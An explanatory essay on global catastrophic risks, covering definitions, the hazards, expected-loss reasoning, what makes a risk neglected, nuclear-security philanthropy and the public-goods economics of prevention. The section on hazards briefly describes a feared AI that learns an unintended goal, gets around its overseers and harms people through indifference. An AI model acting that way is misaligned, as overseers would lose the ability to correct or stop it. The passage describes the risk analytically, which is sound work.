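# Neglected catastrophic risks and whether specialised institutions are better placed to handle them

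## Catastrophic risks and who might deal with them

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, a large asteroid impact, or a pandemic far worse than any in living memory. Defences against these events are very uneven. Around 2019, the organisation overseeing the chemical weapons treaty had about 500 staff, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first published in 2019 of who does what about each large threat, gives both figures. The gap does not obviously reflect the size of the danger, since a disease, unlike a nerve agent, can spread from person to person.

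### Terms

The term "global catastrophic risk" has no fixed definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use it loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They include a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, exclude one that causes 10,000 deaths, and deliberately leave the range in between vague. Later writers mostly set a much higher threshold. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, put it at roughly a tenth of the world's population or a "comparable impact", as quoted by Gizmodo, and Rhodes and Kemp also use 10%. A tenth of today's population of about eight billion is 800 million people, eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million.

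The choice of definition determines which events count as global catastrophes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) collects estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive, which makes it a global catastrophe under the older definition but not the newer one. The Black Death, which may have killed closer to one person in six according to HuffPost, meets both. The newer definition's 10% threshold is a convention that marks an order of magnitude, and a plague that killed 9% of humanity would require the same laboratories and border controls as one that killed 11%. Some organisations don't use a death toll. The American funder Coefficient Giving, when it was called Open Philanthropy, counted any risk bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course.

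Existential risks are the most severe part of this class. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, defines them as risks that intelligent life from Earth dies out prematurely, or that it permanently and drastically loses its potential for a desirable future. The second half of the definition includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. This half is disputed. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds no uniform usage among researchers, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the complaint that most people would not share Bostrom's picture of a desirable future. These disputes do not affect the core distinction between extinction and catastrophes that leave survivors. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people who could change the rules afterwards. Nobody could learn from an extinction,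 and most safety institutions, such as aviation regulators, have become good at their work by learning from accidents.

A *hazard* is the thing that could directly cause a catastrophe, such as an asteroid, a pathogen or an AI system. A *mandate* is an institution's formal task and legal authority, which can be much narrower than its activities. For example, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has hosted yearly summits on AI since 2017, but its authority covers telecommunications, and Rhodes and Kemp think it politically unlikely that governments will extend it to AI. A *specialised institution* is a body whose main task is dealing with one hazard or one family of hazards, such as the organisation for chemical weapons. The United Nations General Assembly does not qualify, because it may debate any of these subjects.

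### The hazards and the people who could act on them

The table lists the main hazards. Its last column follows Rhodes and Kemp and describes the position around 2019.

| Hazard | Origin | Route to mass death | Who was acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Natural | Dust and soot block sunlight; harvests fail | Space agencies, a UN committee on outer space |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Natural | Local destruction, then the same loss of sunlight | Volcano observatories, scientific associations |
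| Pandemic | Natural, or accidental after a laboratory escape | Infection, then breakdown of essential services | World Health Organization, national health agencies |
| Biological weapons | Deliberate | Release of a natural or engineered pathogen | Treaty members, a three-person support unit |
| Chemical weapons | Deliberate | Poisoning | Treaty members, a large inspectorate |
| Nuclear war | Deliberate or accidental | Blast and fire, then smoke, cold and famine | Nuclear-armed states, UN bodies, nuclear inspectors |
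| Climate change | Accidental side effect of industry | Heat, drought, famine, conflict | States under the UN climate treaties |
| Solar geoengineering (dimming sunlight to cool the planet) | Technological | Unforeseen disruption of the climate | Researchers; no treaty of its own |
| Advanced AI | Technological; deliberate or accidental | Misuse, or loss of control over the system | AI companies, researchers, campaign groups |

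The origins of these risks overlap, and it is debatable which risks count as natural. Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume classes plagues as unintended consequences of human action. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise counts natural pandemics among the threats linked to human activity, because contact between people does so much to spread them. Rhodes and Kemp add a category for risks that nobody has yet identified. Such risks are hard to include in a table, but Rhodes and Kemp suggest pooling the forecasting exercises that governments and science academies already run separately.

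The origin of a risk affects who can reduce it. Treaties can't deter an asteroid, so the people who can help are astronomers and space agencies. Against a deliberate attack, states have police, armies and the power to make law. Treaty bodies can inspect and report, but only as far as their member states have allowed. If the hazard comes from a laboratory or data centre, the company or university that owns it can prevent an accident more directly than diplomats can. Scientists often run the monitoring that others rely on, sometimes with no formal duty to continue. Rhodes and Kemp think the asteroid arrangements work well technically, but worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. Campaigners and foundations have no formal authority, but they can still influence policy and fund research. A civil society campaign was pivotal in bringing about the treaty that prohibits nuclear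 weapons, and the Rhodes and Kemp survey was written for the Global Challenges Foundation.

Sorting by hazard can also hide what the hazards share. A large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all throw soot or fine particles into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Deflecting an asteroid helps only against asteroids, but a plan for feeding people through several failed harvests would help with all three. General disaster agencies are responsible for that plan, but Rhodes and Kemp doubt that general disaster arrangements could cope with a supervolcano or the aftermath of a large nuclear war.

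The fears about advanced AI are less familiar than those about bombs or plague. The most straightforward is that a government or a small group could misuse a capable system to wage war more destructively, or to develop a pathogen that its members lack the skill to make alone. People also fear systems that pursue aims nobody intended. Developers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train it, adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well on some measure, and a system can score well while having learned a different goal from the one they intended. People can limit the damage as long as they can notice the difference and correct the system or switch it off. Loss of control means that they no longer can. A system that planned better than its overseers might find ways around their oversight, and ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how its actions, such as altering the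 environment on a large scale, could then kill people because it was indifferent to whether they lived. Specialists disagree about how seriously to take this risk. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that he cites, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or something equally bad, depending on how the question was worded. Many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

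### Expected loss

To compare a rare disaster with a common one, analysts multiply the probability of the event by the harm it would do. Baum (2009), in a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives this product as the general definition of risk; another name for it is expected loss:

expected loss = probability × harm

A hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of killing a billion people has an expected loss of one million deaths per century. If earthquakes in some region kill 20,000 people once a decade, they cause 200,000 deaths per century. The rare hazard therefore causes five times as many expected deaths, even though it would kill nobody in 999 centuries out of 1,000. If its probability were 1 in 10,000 instead, its expected loss would be 100,000 deaths, half that of the earthquakes.

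The harm a catastrophe would do is also hard to determine. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that much of the damage from many kinds of disaster comes afterwards, through the disruption of social order, so counting only the people killed directly may greatly understate it. For extinction, the answer also depends on whether the loss includes people who would otherwise have been born later. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, say that it does, and for them even a small probability of extinction can outweigh nearly everything else. Critics reply that this view draws attention away from catastrophes already harming people alive today.

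But the probability is usually the less reliable of the two numbers. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes. The evidence on asteroids is almost as good. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of those wider than a kilometre, so the estimated chance of an impact of that size in the coming century, about 1 in 120,000, rests largely on observation. Human survival so far is also evidence about natural hazards as a group. The genus *Homo* is roughly two million years old. If natural events had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping it out each year, its chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose result ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, used this kind of reasoning to put the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. The argument works well for the hazards themselves, such as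 asteroids and volcanoes, but poorly for modern societies because, as Baum has objected, early humans did not depend on power grids and long supply chains.

No such record exists for new technologies. Researchers rely instead on models and expert judgement, which can produce widely varying estimates. Physicists who assessed whether a particle collider in the United States might destroy the Earth gave probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million, a 500-fold range. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere, and therefore about whether billions would starve. Hindsight is not much help either. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and no later evidence can show whether he was right, because the crisis happened once and ended peacefully.

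The best-known overall figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who judged the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century to be about one in six, with AI contributing the largest part. Ord claims only that such numbers are of the right order of magnitude. A 2008 survey of specialists arrived at a similar figure, 19% for extinction before 2100, but agreement between two sets of judgements adds less confidence than agreement between two independent measurements would. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's estimates, which seems fair. The true risks could still be large, since a guess can err in either direction. But a claim about which hazard should get the next million pounds should hold even if the probability changes tenfold, or else come with a warning.

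### Where the question came from

Beard and Torres (2020), in *Ripples on the great sea of life*, trace worries about human extinction to the nineteenth century, but date the academic field to the last two decades. Organised effort began between those dates, with nuclear weapons. In 1945 scientists and engineers who had built the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to warn the public about the consequences of using it. They knew more about the hazard than almost anyone but had no mandate over it. They feared that military secrecy would let leaders drift into nuclear confrontation without their citizens' consent. In 1947 they devised the Doomsday Clock to convey the particular peril of nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin's *Journal overview*.

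Books comparing many hazards came much later. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American federal judge, discussed asteroids, bioterrorism, dangerous experiments and climate change, and asked how law and cost-benefit analysis could help address them. Bostrom had already introduced the concept of existential risk, and in their 2008 volume he and Cirkovic gave a practical reason for studying these threats together. Attention is scarce and prevention costs money. People who consider dangers separately may focus on the one or two that have attracted public or expert attention and neglect others that are worse or easier to reduce. They may also adopt a precaution against one danger that creates another. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord extended the comparison by estimating a probability for each of the main risks.

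Rhodes and Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, examined who is responsible for preventing each catastrophe rather than how likely it is. They found that international law covers several of the hazards, usually inadequately, and barely covers others, and that no central body has the power to coordinate the response or watch for new hazards. Their survey also shows that having many institutions does not guarantee good protection. Climate change has treaties, funds and a scientific panel, which in their judgement have failed to prevent the world from heading towards dangerous warming, while the small and mostly technical network that watches for asteroids seems to be effective.

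Why do some risks that could kill hundreds of millions of people receive so little funding, staff and legislation? And is it reasonable for the rest of us to leave each risk to specialists because they are better placed to deal with it? People rightly do this all the time in ordinary life. For example, hardly anyone inspects a chemical plant before moving to the town beside it. Relying on specialists in this way is reasonable when there is a competent inspector who has the authority to enter the plant and does the inspections.

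## What it means for a risk to be neglected

Someone who calls a risk neglected may mean that few people work on it, that few work on it relative to its size, that more people should work on it, or that no institution is responsible for dealing with it. These are separate claims, and each needs its own argument. Most of the disagreement is about whether the fact that few people work on a risk means that more should.

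### Four meanings of the word

The simplest measure of neglect is the absolute amount of money or staff devoted to a risk. Biological weapons are neglected by this measure, since their treaty's support unit has a staff of three. But they don't lack a mandate, because they have a treaty and a body with a formal task. Solar geoengineering is neglected in the opposite way, since researchers study it but it has no treaty of its own.

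A budget can also be small relative to the danger it addresses. The rare hazard discussed earlier has an expected loss of one million deaths per century, or 10,000 a year. If the world spends $50 million a year on it, that is $5,000 per expected death. A regional flood risk with 100 expected deaths a year and an annual budget of $5 million gets $50,000 per expected death, ten times as much, although its total budget is only a tenth the size.

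A risk gets too little money when a dollar moved to it from some other use would prevent more harm than it does now. This is hard to establish, and budgets alone are not enough to do it. Nobody spends money on preventing nearby stars from exploding, which is reasonable because nobody could prevent it. The network that watches for asteroids is small, but it has already found nearly all the large ones, so another telescope would add little to that search. Climate change gets far more money than asteroids and may still get too little.

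Writers on charitable priorities mostly call a problem "neglected" when it receives few resources in absolute terms. They treat this as a clue that more money would do a lot of good.

### The three-factor formula

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They compare problems by importance, tractability (how readily extra work makes progress) and neglectedness. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement, describes an informal version of this method, in which one problem ranks above another if it scores higher on all three criteria. If each problem scores higher on at least one criterion, the informal version gives no ranking.

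Numbers remove that limit. The careers charity 80,000 Hours sets out a numerical version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, where importance and tractability go by the names "scale" and "solvability". It is a product of three ratios:

(good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

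Importance is the good done per percent of the problem solved, tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the shared terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. Neglectedness is higher for small budgets because a dollar is a larger percentage of them.

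The tractability ratio is the hardest to estimate. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the charity used to give it a qualitative score, and in 2017 began asking what share of a problem doubling resources would solve. Doubling them might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only another 1% where it is slow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two risks each cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, and that a 1% larger budget would reduce either risk by 0.1%. They differ only in how much the world already spends on them.

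| | Risk with $50 million a year | Risk with $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented by solving 1% of the problem | 100 a year | 100 a year |
| Share of the problem solved by a 1% larger budget | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a 1% larger budget | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Cost of preventing one death | $50,000 | $5 million |

In the table, an extra dollar does a hundred times more good at the smaller budget because the second row has the same entry for both risks, meaning that a 1% budget increase solves as much of one problem as of the other. That assumption needs justification, since 1% is half a million dollars in one case and fifty million in the other.

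### Logarithmic returns

The usual answer is that returns are roughly logarithmic. Let R be the money spent on a problem and B the benefit. Then

B = k ln R + c

where c is a constant and k is larger for problems that are more important or more tractable. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount every time R doubles. Going from $50 million to $100 million therefore achieves as much as going from $5 billion to $10 billion. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

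dB/dR = k/R

If k is equal, the next dollar is worth 100 times as much at a budget of $50 million as at one of $5 billion. The advantage shrinks for larger sums. An extra $50 million would double the smaller budget, for a gain of 0.69k, and would raise the larger one by 1%, for a gain of about 0.01k, so the ratio is about 70.

The argument for expecting logarithmic returns starts from not knowing how much work a problem needs. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* considers how to estimate the chances of success on such problems, for example building an economical fusion reactor. Suppose a solution might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion, and each of the four tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the true cost. Each step then carries a 25% chance. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million costs $90 million and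 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The next 25 points cost $900 million. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that expected benefits often follow this pattern, and went on to consider whole research fields and areas such as lobbying for a range of policies. In a field with many tasks, returns also fall because sensible people do the cheap and useful ones first.

Neither reason determines k. If the risk with $5 billion were a hundred times more important than the other, the next dollar would do equal good on either risk. A large problem may also have many more cheap tasks than a small one, so a budget of billions can still leave plenty of good work unfunded.

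### Objections to the inference

Some work, such as building a satellite or passing a law, does no good until it is complete. Suppose that spending on either of the two risks achieves nothing until it reaches $1 billion a year. An extra dollar for the risk with $5 billion still reduces the danger slightly, but even an extra $900 million for the risk with $50 million achieves nothing. A small donor acting alone would therefore do more good by giving to the less neglected risk, which is the opposite of what the inference from neglect implies.

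A group of donors with $950 million would reach a different conclusion. If reaching $1 billion halved the danger, they would prevent 5,000 expected deaths a year at $190,000 each, far less than the $5 million it costs to prevent one at the larger budget. So the value of a donation can depend on whether other donors will join in. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) says that most promising projects in nuclear work have for decades needed more than an individual funder could provide. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was promoting a pooled fund when it wrote this, but the claim is plausible for projects that need staff for many years.

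Another reply doesn't require a large donor. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, any dollar might cross it. By the same argument from ignorance, the threshold is as likely to lie between $50 million and $100 million as between $5 billion and $10 billion, so a dollar is more likely to cross it at the smaller budget. This reply works for open research problems but not for a satellite, whose price is known.

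Returns can even rise for a while. A new field may need years of groundwork before anyone knows which projects are worth doing, and people who join afterwards achieve more than the pioneers did. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder therefore replace neglectedness with "leverage", meaning the effect of existing work on the value of additional work. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* explains that their version also covers constant and rising returns, while the older one suits diminishing returns, especially logarithmic ones. However, leverage is harder to look up than a budget.

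Another objection is that a risk may be neglected because other funders know that money does less good there. If they all shared a donor's values and knew the returns on every risk, they would move money to where the next dollar did more good, until it did the same good for every funded risk. With logarithmic returns, k/R would then be equal for all funded risks, so a risk with a hundredth of another's funding would also have a hundredth of its k, and the hundredfold advantage would vanish. Risks with no funding would be those where even the first dollar did less good than a dollar elsewhere, so choosing them because they were neglected would be a mistake.

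Real funders are far less well informed than this, and they disagree about values. But the objection still applies if they know something that the newcomer does not, because low spending is then some evidence of low promise. If the smaller budget reflects a k ten times lower, the advantage in the example drops from a hundredfold to tenfold. That is still worth having, but a second correction of that size would eliminate it.

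The best response to low spending on a risk is to find out why it is low. A government may ignore a danger because most of the victims would live abroad or have not yet been born. A donor who cares about those people cannot infer from this whether the work would succeed. If experienced funders tried the work for ten years and gave up, the donor has more reason to doubt that it would.

Double counting is a more practical problem. Effective Altruism Concepts cites a warning from the writer Robert Wiblin that the boundaries between the three factors (size, ease of progress and neglect) are vague. A risk may still be large because nobody has worked on it, and easy to reduce because nobody has tried the obvious measures. An assessor who scores all three factors then counts the same fact three times. One remedy is to ask how large the risk would be if nobody were working on it, and how easy progress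 would be compared with equally neglected problems.

Multiplying the three ratios avoids double counting as long as people stick to the definitions. The method can be criticised as redundant, because the product is the good done per dollar, which could be estimated directly without asking what the world already spends. In its defence, many people find it easier to judge what a doubled budget would achieve than what a thousand dollars would. Where a costed proposal exists, though, there seems to be little reason to estimate the three factors separately.

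Analysts also choose where to draw the boundary of a "problem". Founders Pledge reports that backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, meaning unofficial talks between current, former and likely future officials of rival powers, gets only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. Using that figure for R, instead of a budget of billions for nuclear risk as a whole, makes the next dollar look a thousand times more valuable. The comparison is fair only if the analyst also lowers the estimate of importance, because backchannel talks could remove at most part of the danger. Combining the budget for one part of a problem with the importance of the whole can make almost anything look neglected.

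### Nuclear risk as a test

Treaties and inspectors already cover nuclear war, so institutions have a mandate to address it. Whether it lacks money depends on which funders are counted. Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) puts private philanthropy on nuclear issues at an average of about $47 million a year from 2014 to 2020. Yearly totals vary widely. A prediction-market question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, cites a database of foundation grants that recorded $45.9 million in 2016, $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. These figures are second-hand, and grants reported late may since have raised the later ones.

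Governments spend far more on reducing nuclear risk than philanthropists do. One rough estimate, based on a guessed range of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for all such work, has a mean of about $4 billion. Losing all philanthropic funding would cut the total by about 1.2% at the mean, 4.7% at the low end of the range and 0.5% at the high end.

Toma compares philanthropic spending with the much larger $63.4 billion a year that the US government spends. She also points out that governments invest heavily in nuclear weapons capabilities, which makes government spending an awkward measure of effort against the risk. A believer in deterrence would count a missile submarine as protection against nuclear war, while a supporter of disarmament would count it as part of the hazard, so they would disagree about R even before discussing returns.

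Philanthropic funding suffered its best-known loss when the MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, left the field of nuclear security. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reports that it gave roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020. Toma puts its giving at an average of about $15 million a year, a third of all philanthropy on the subject, while Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts it at around $20 million. In 2021 the foundation announced a last round of about $30 million over three years, which it spread over 52 grants.

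The MacArthur Foundation's reason bears on the objection about informed funders. In 2015 its board adopted a "Big Bet" to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that staff saw no "line of sight" to such ambitious goals in the time available. An experienced funder with outside evaluators had decided that the work would not succeed, which might suggest that other funders should stay away too.

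The MacArthur Foundation's evaluation is only limited evidence about whether work on nuclear risk can succeed. The foundation describes it as a test of its own strategy and deadlines, and as one of several inputs to the decision. A poor prospect of eliminating all those stockpiles within ten years is weak evidence about the prospects for crisis hotlines or the training of analysts. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls it "puzzling" that the board did not choose more attainable nuclear goals. The association had an obvious financial interest, since MacArthur provided $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget, but the question is a good one.

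MacArthur was also one of many foundations to leave the field. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Hewlett Foundation's nuclear programme began in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Some funders thought that arms control had stalled, and a MacArthur vice-president observed in 2001 that many analysts doubted whether private support had done much to end the Cold War. But foundations were also turning to terrorism and civil wars, and that change of interest doesn't show that their earlier grants had failed. Together, the departures are some evidence that the work is hard to do well, but weak evidence about any particular project.

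Toma expected MacArthur's exit to cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She also calculated that the gap after 2023 would be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give around $10 million. Individual groups could lose a much larger share of their funding. John Tierney, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reported losing $335,000 a year, the center's largest grant. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees say the nuclear field had the most acute difficulties of all the fields MacArthur was leaving, because it had so few other funders. MacArthur's commissioned evaluation of its final grants was less negative. According to the foundation's summary, many core organisations made progress on funding, though the exit came at a "sensitive moment" when nuclear risks were heightened.

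A modest amount of new money has arrived since. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million over two years, or about $5 million a year. Carnegie pledged up to $4 million of it, but it was already the largest private funder in the field, so it might have given some of that anyway. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) connected the launch with growing talk of nuclear weapons in France, Germany, Poland and South Korea. The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that the consortium chose 12 of them, about one in forty, for a total of $5.44 million. The number of applications suggests that the field could use more money than it gets, although applying takes little effort, so it doesn't show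 that hundreds of good projects went unfunded.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), published in January, lists grants to 20 organisations. Eight of the grants, worth about $3 million, came from the consortium's call, so adding $8.2 million to $5.44 million would count them twice. If those eight are among the 12 chosen projects, the two announcements total about $10.7 million. Neither figure is an annual total for the field, since other foundations also make grants. The consortium opened a second round in April with Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

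How much the losses matter depends on whether government money can pay for the same work. Suppose returns are logarithmic and $15 million a year disappears. If all $4 billion is interchangeable, the value of the next dollar rises by about 0.4%, and MacArthur's exit is hardly a reason to give. If philanthropy pays for work that governments don't, the relevant budget falls from $47 million to $32 million, and the value of the next dollar rises by 47%.

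Toma argues for the second view. In her account, governments pursue narrow national security aims, and someone outside government has to check decisions that could kill people everywhere. Persbo and Seyle's history complicates this. When foundations withdrew in the 2000s, many groups turned to governments for money, so public funds can evidently pay for some of the work, though those funds then shrank as well.

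Carnegie's grants fund a mix of work. The University of Wisconsin received $300,000 for an open model of the consequences of nuclear conflict, which a public science agency could fund just as well. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre received the same amount to estimate China's fissile stocks from open sources. Intelligence agencies presumably make such estimates already, but outsiders can't check them. The National Security Archive Fund received $350,000 to study American nuclear targeting, accident protocols and the president's authority to launch. A government could commission that study too, but it would be funding an examination of its own conduct and could withdraw the money if it disliked the findings. For independent scrutiny of nuclear policy, $4 billion seems the wrong denominator, because such scrutiny can be badly neglected even though nuclear risk as a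 whole has billions of dollars and several institutions devoted to it.

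## Public goods and weak incentives to pay for prevention

A government has little reason to pay for scrutiny of its own nuclear policy. More generally, economists argue that spending on protection against catastrophic risks is low because whoever pays receives only a small part of the benefit.

Protection against a global catastrophe is a *global public good*, which means it benefits every country, including those that did not pay for it. If one country deflects an asteroid, it cannot exclude its neighbours from the benefit, and protecting them does not make it any less safe. Each government can therefore hope that another will pay, which economists call free-riding. A state can tax everyone within its borders who benefits from a public good, but there is no world government to tax countries, so agreements between them have to be self-enforcing, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in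 the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, expressed the problem in symbols in his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Let M be the effort that goes into reducing a risk. Then

MSB(M) > MPB(M)

The marginal social benefit (MSB) is what everyone together gains from one more unit of effort. The marginal private benefit (MPB) is what the person, company or government paying for that unit gains. Spending is too low when the next unit costs less than its MSB but more than its MPB, because the unit is then worth buying but no single payer gains enough to justify buying it. An MSB greater than the MPB does not by itself show that the world spends too little, since some measures cost more than they are worth even to humanity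 as a whole.

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and saves the world $100 billion in expected losses. A country will pay for it alone only if it receives more than 10% of the benefit, since a smaller share is worth less than the cost. A country that receives 25% gains $25 billion, so it will pay. But if 25 countries each received 4%, none would pay alone, although splitting the cost equally would give each of them $4 billion in benefits for $400 million.

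It therefore helps everyone if one country has a lot to lose, and Barrett counts such asymmetries among the things that make public goods easier to supply. But that country may still spend too little. Suppose that another $10 billion would save $30 billion more. The country with 25% would gain only $7.5 billion and would not pay for it, so the world would miss a net gain of $20 billion. A country's share also depends on how one measures the loss. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but roughly a quarter of its economic output, so its share of a financial loss would be much larger than its share of a death toll.

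### Future people and new technology

Most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival may not have been born yet. They cannot vote, buy insurance or sue anyone for endangering them, so their interests affect decisions only to the extent that living people choose to consider them. Leigh describes this as an intergenerational externality. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision.

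His argument depends on counting the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, as longtermists do. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value.

Discounting, the conventional practice of counting benefits for less the later they arrive, also gives future people less weight. At 5% a year, one life today counts as much as about 39 billion lives five centuries from now, and at 1% as much as about 145. Discounting money is easier to defend, because people can invest it and because their descendants will probably be richer and need an extra dollar less. But these reasons don't make a later death matter less than an earlier one.

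A separate problem concerns new technology. Leigh makes the probability of extinction, p, depend on two stocks:

p = p(A, D)

Here A is dangerous capability, which raises p, and D is defensive capacity, which lowers it. In biology, A includes cheap DNA synthesis, while D includes disease surveillance and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. Efforts to reduce the risk can slow the growth of A or speed up that of D. But companies earn more from A, because a developer can sell a more capable AI system and keep the profits, while a safeguard that prevents a global disaster also protects its rivals, who pay nothing for it.

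Leigh cites researchers who assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered for about $100,000. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences would make such work harder for a terrorist, but a supplier that screens bears the expense and may lose customers to one that does not.

Some safeguards pay for themselves. Customers dislike AI systems that ignore instructions, so developers profit from fixing that fault. Legal liability can give companies a reason to prevent other accidents. Liability works poorly for global catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it after human extinction.

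### Barrett's types of public good

Free-riding is a much greater obstacle to preventing some hazards than others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the result. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his classification. The table gives one example hazard for each of four of his types. A fifth type, agreement on common standards, raises few enforcement problems.

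| Type | What protection depends on | Hazard | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The most capable country or coalition | Asteroid on course for Earth | Delay while capable countries argue about the bill |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Pandemic | Gaps in poor or collapsing states |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change | Too little effort from nearly everyone |
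| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Nuclear war | Agreements that are hard to enforce |

*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in *Resources*, imagines astronomers discovering that a massive asteroid will strike in 25 years and almost certainly wipe out humanity. A single country would have reason to deflect it alone, but the certainty of the impact makes this an easy case. The actual odds of an impact by an asteroid wider than a kilometre are 1 in 120,000 per century. If such an impact killed 800 million people, the expected loss would be about 67 deaths a year, just under three of them American. At $10 million a life, removing the whole risk would be worth about $27 million a year to the United States, which is easily affordable for one government but only a modest incentive to act. Even when one country could supply a good alone, Anomaly (2009), in a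 review of *Why Cooperate?*, expects undersupply, because leaders would rather impose the cost on another country that could pay.

Pandemics are harder because one uncontrolled outbreak can reach everybody. The campaign against smallpox needed the active cooperation of every country, and the last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. *Resources* expresses doubt that eradication would succeed today, since Somalia's government fell in 1991. Rich countries had a selfish reason to help, because eradication let them stop using a costly and dangerous vaccine. When protection depends on the weakest country, a rich government may gain more from paying for a laboratory abroad than from improving its own.

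Most countries have little incentive to cut greenhouse gas emissions, because each bears the full cost of its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, overcame a similar problem with trade sanctions against countries that stayed out or failed to comply. The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries and had no comparable penalty. Anomaly adds that the chemicals destroying the ozone layer had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels did not, so Kyoto might have failed even if it had been better drafted.

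Free-riding gets worse when countries don't know how much effort is needed to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose they know that 100 units of effort will avert a catastrophe that would cost each of them $500 billion, and that each unit costs $8 billion. If the others have supplied 99 units, any country would pay $8 billion for the last one to avoid losing $500 billion. Now suppose the amount needed is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Within that range, each additional unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $5 billion to the country supplying it. That country won't pay $8 billion for the unit, even if twenty countries would together gain $100 billion from it.

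Barrett's work on climate negotiations reaches a similar result. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe can lead countries to set a weak collective target, pledge less than the target requires and then do less than they pledged. Barrett's *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that they have a collective interest in avoiding.

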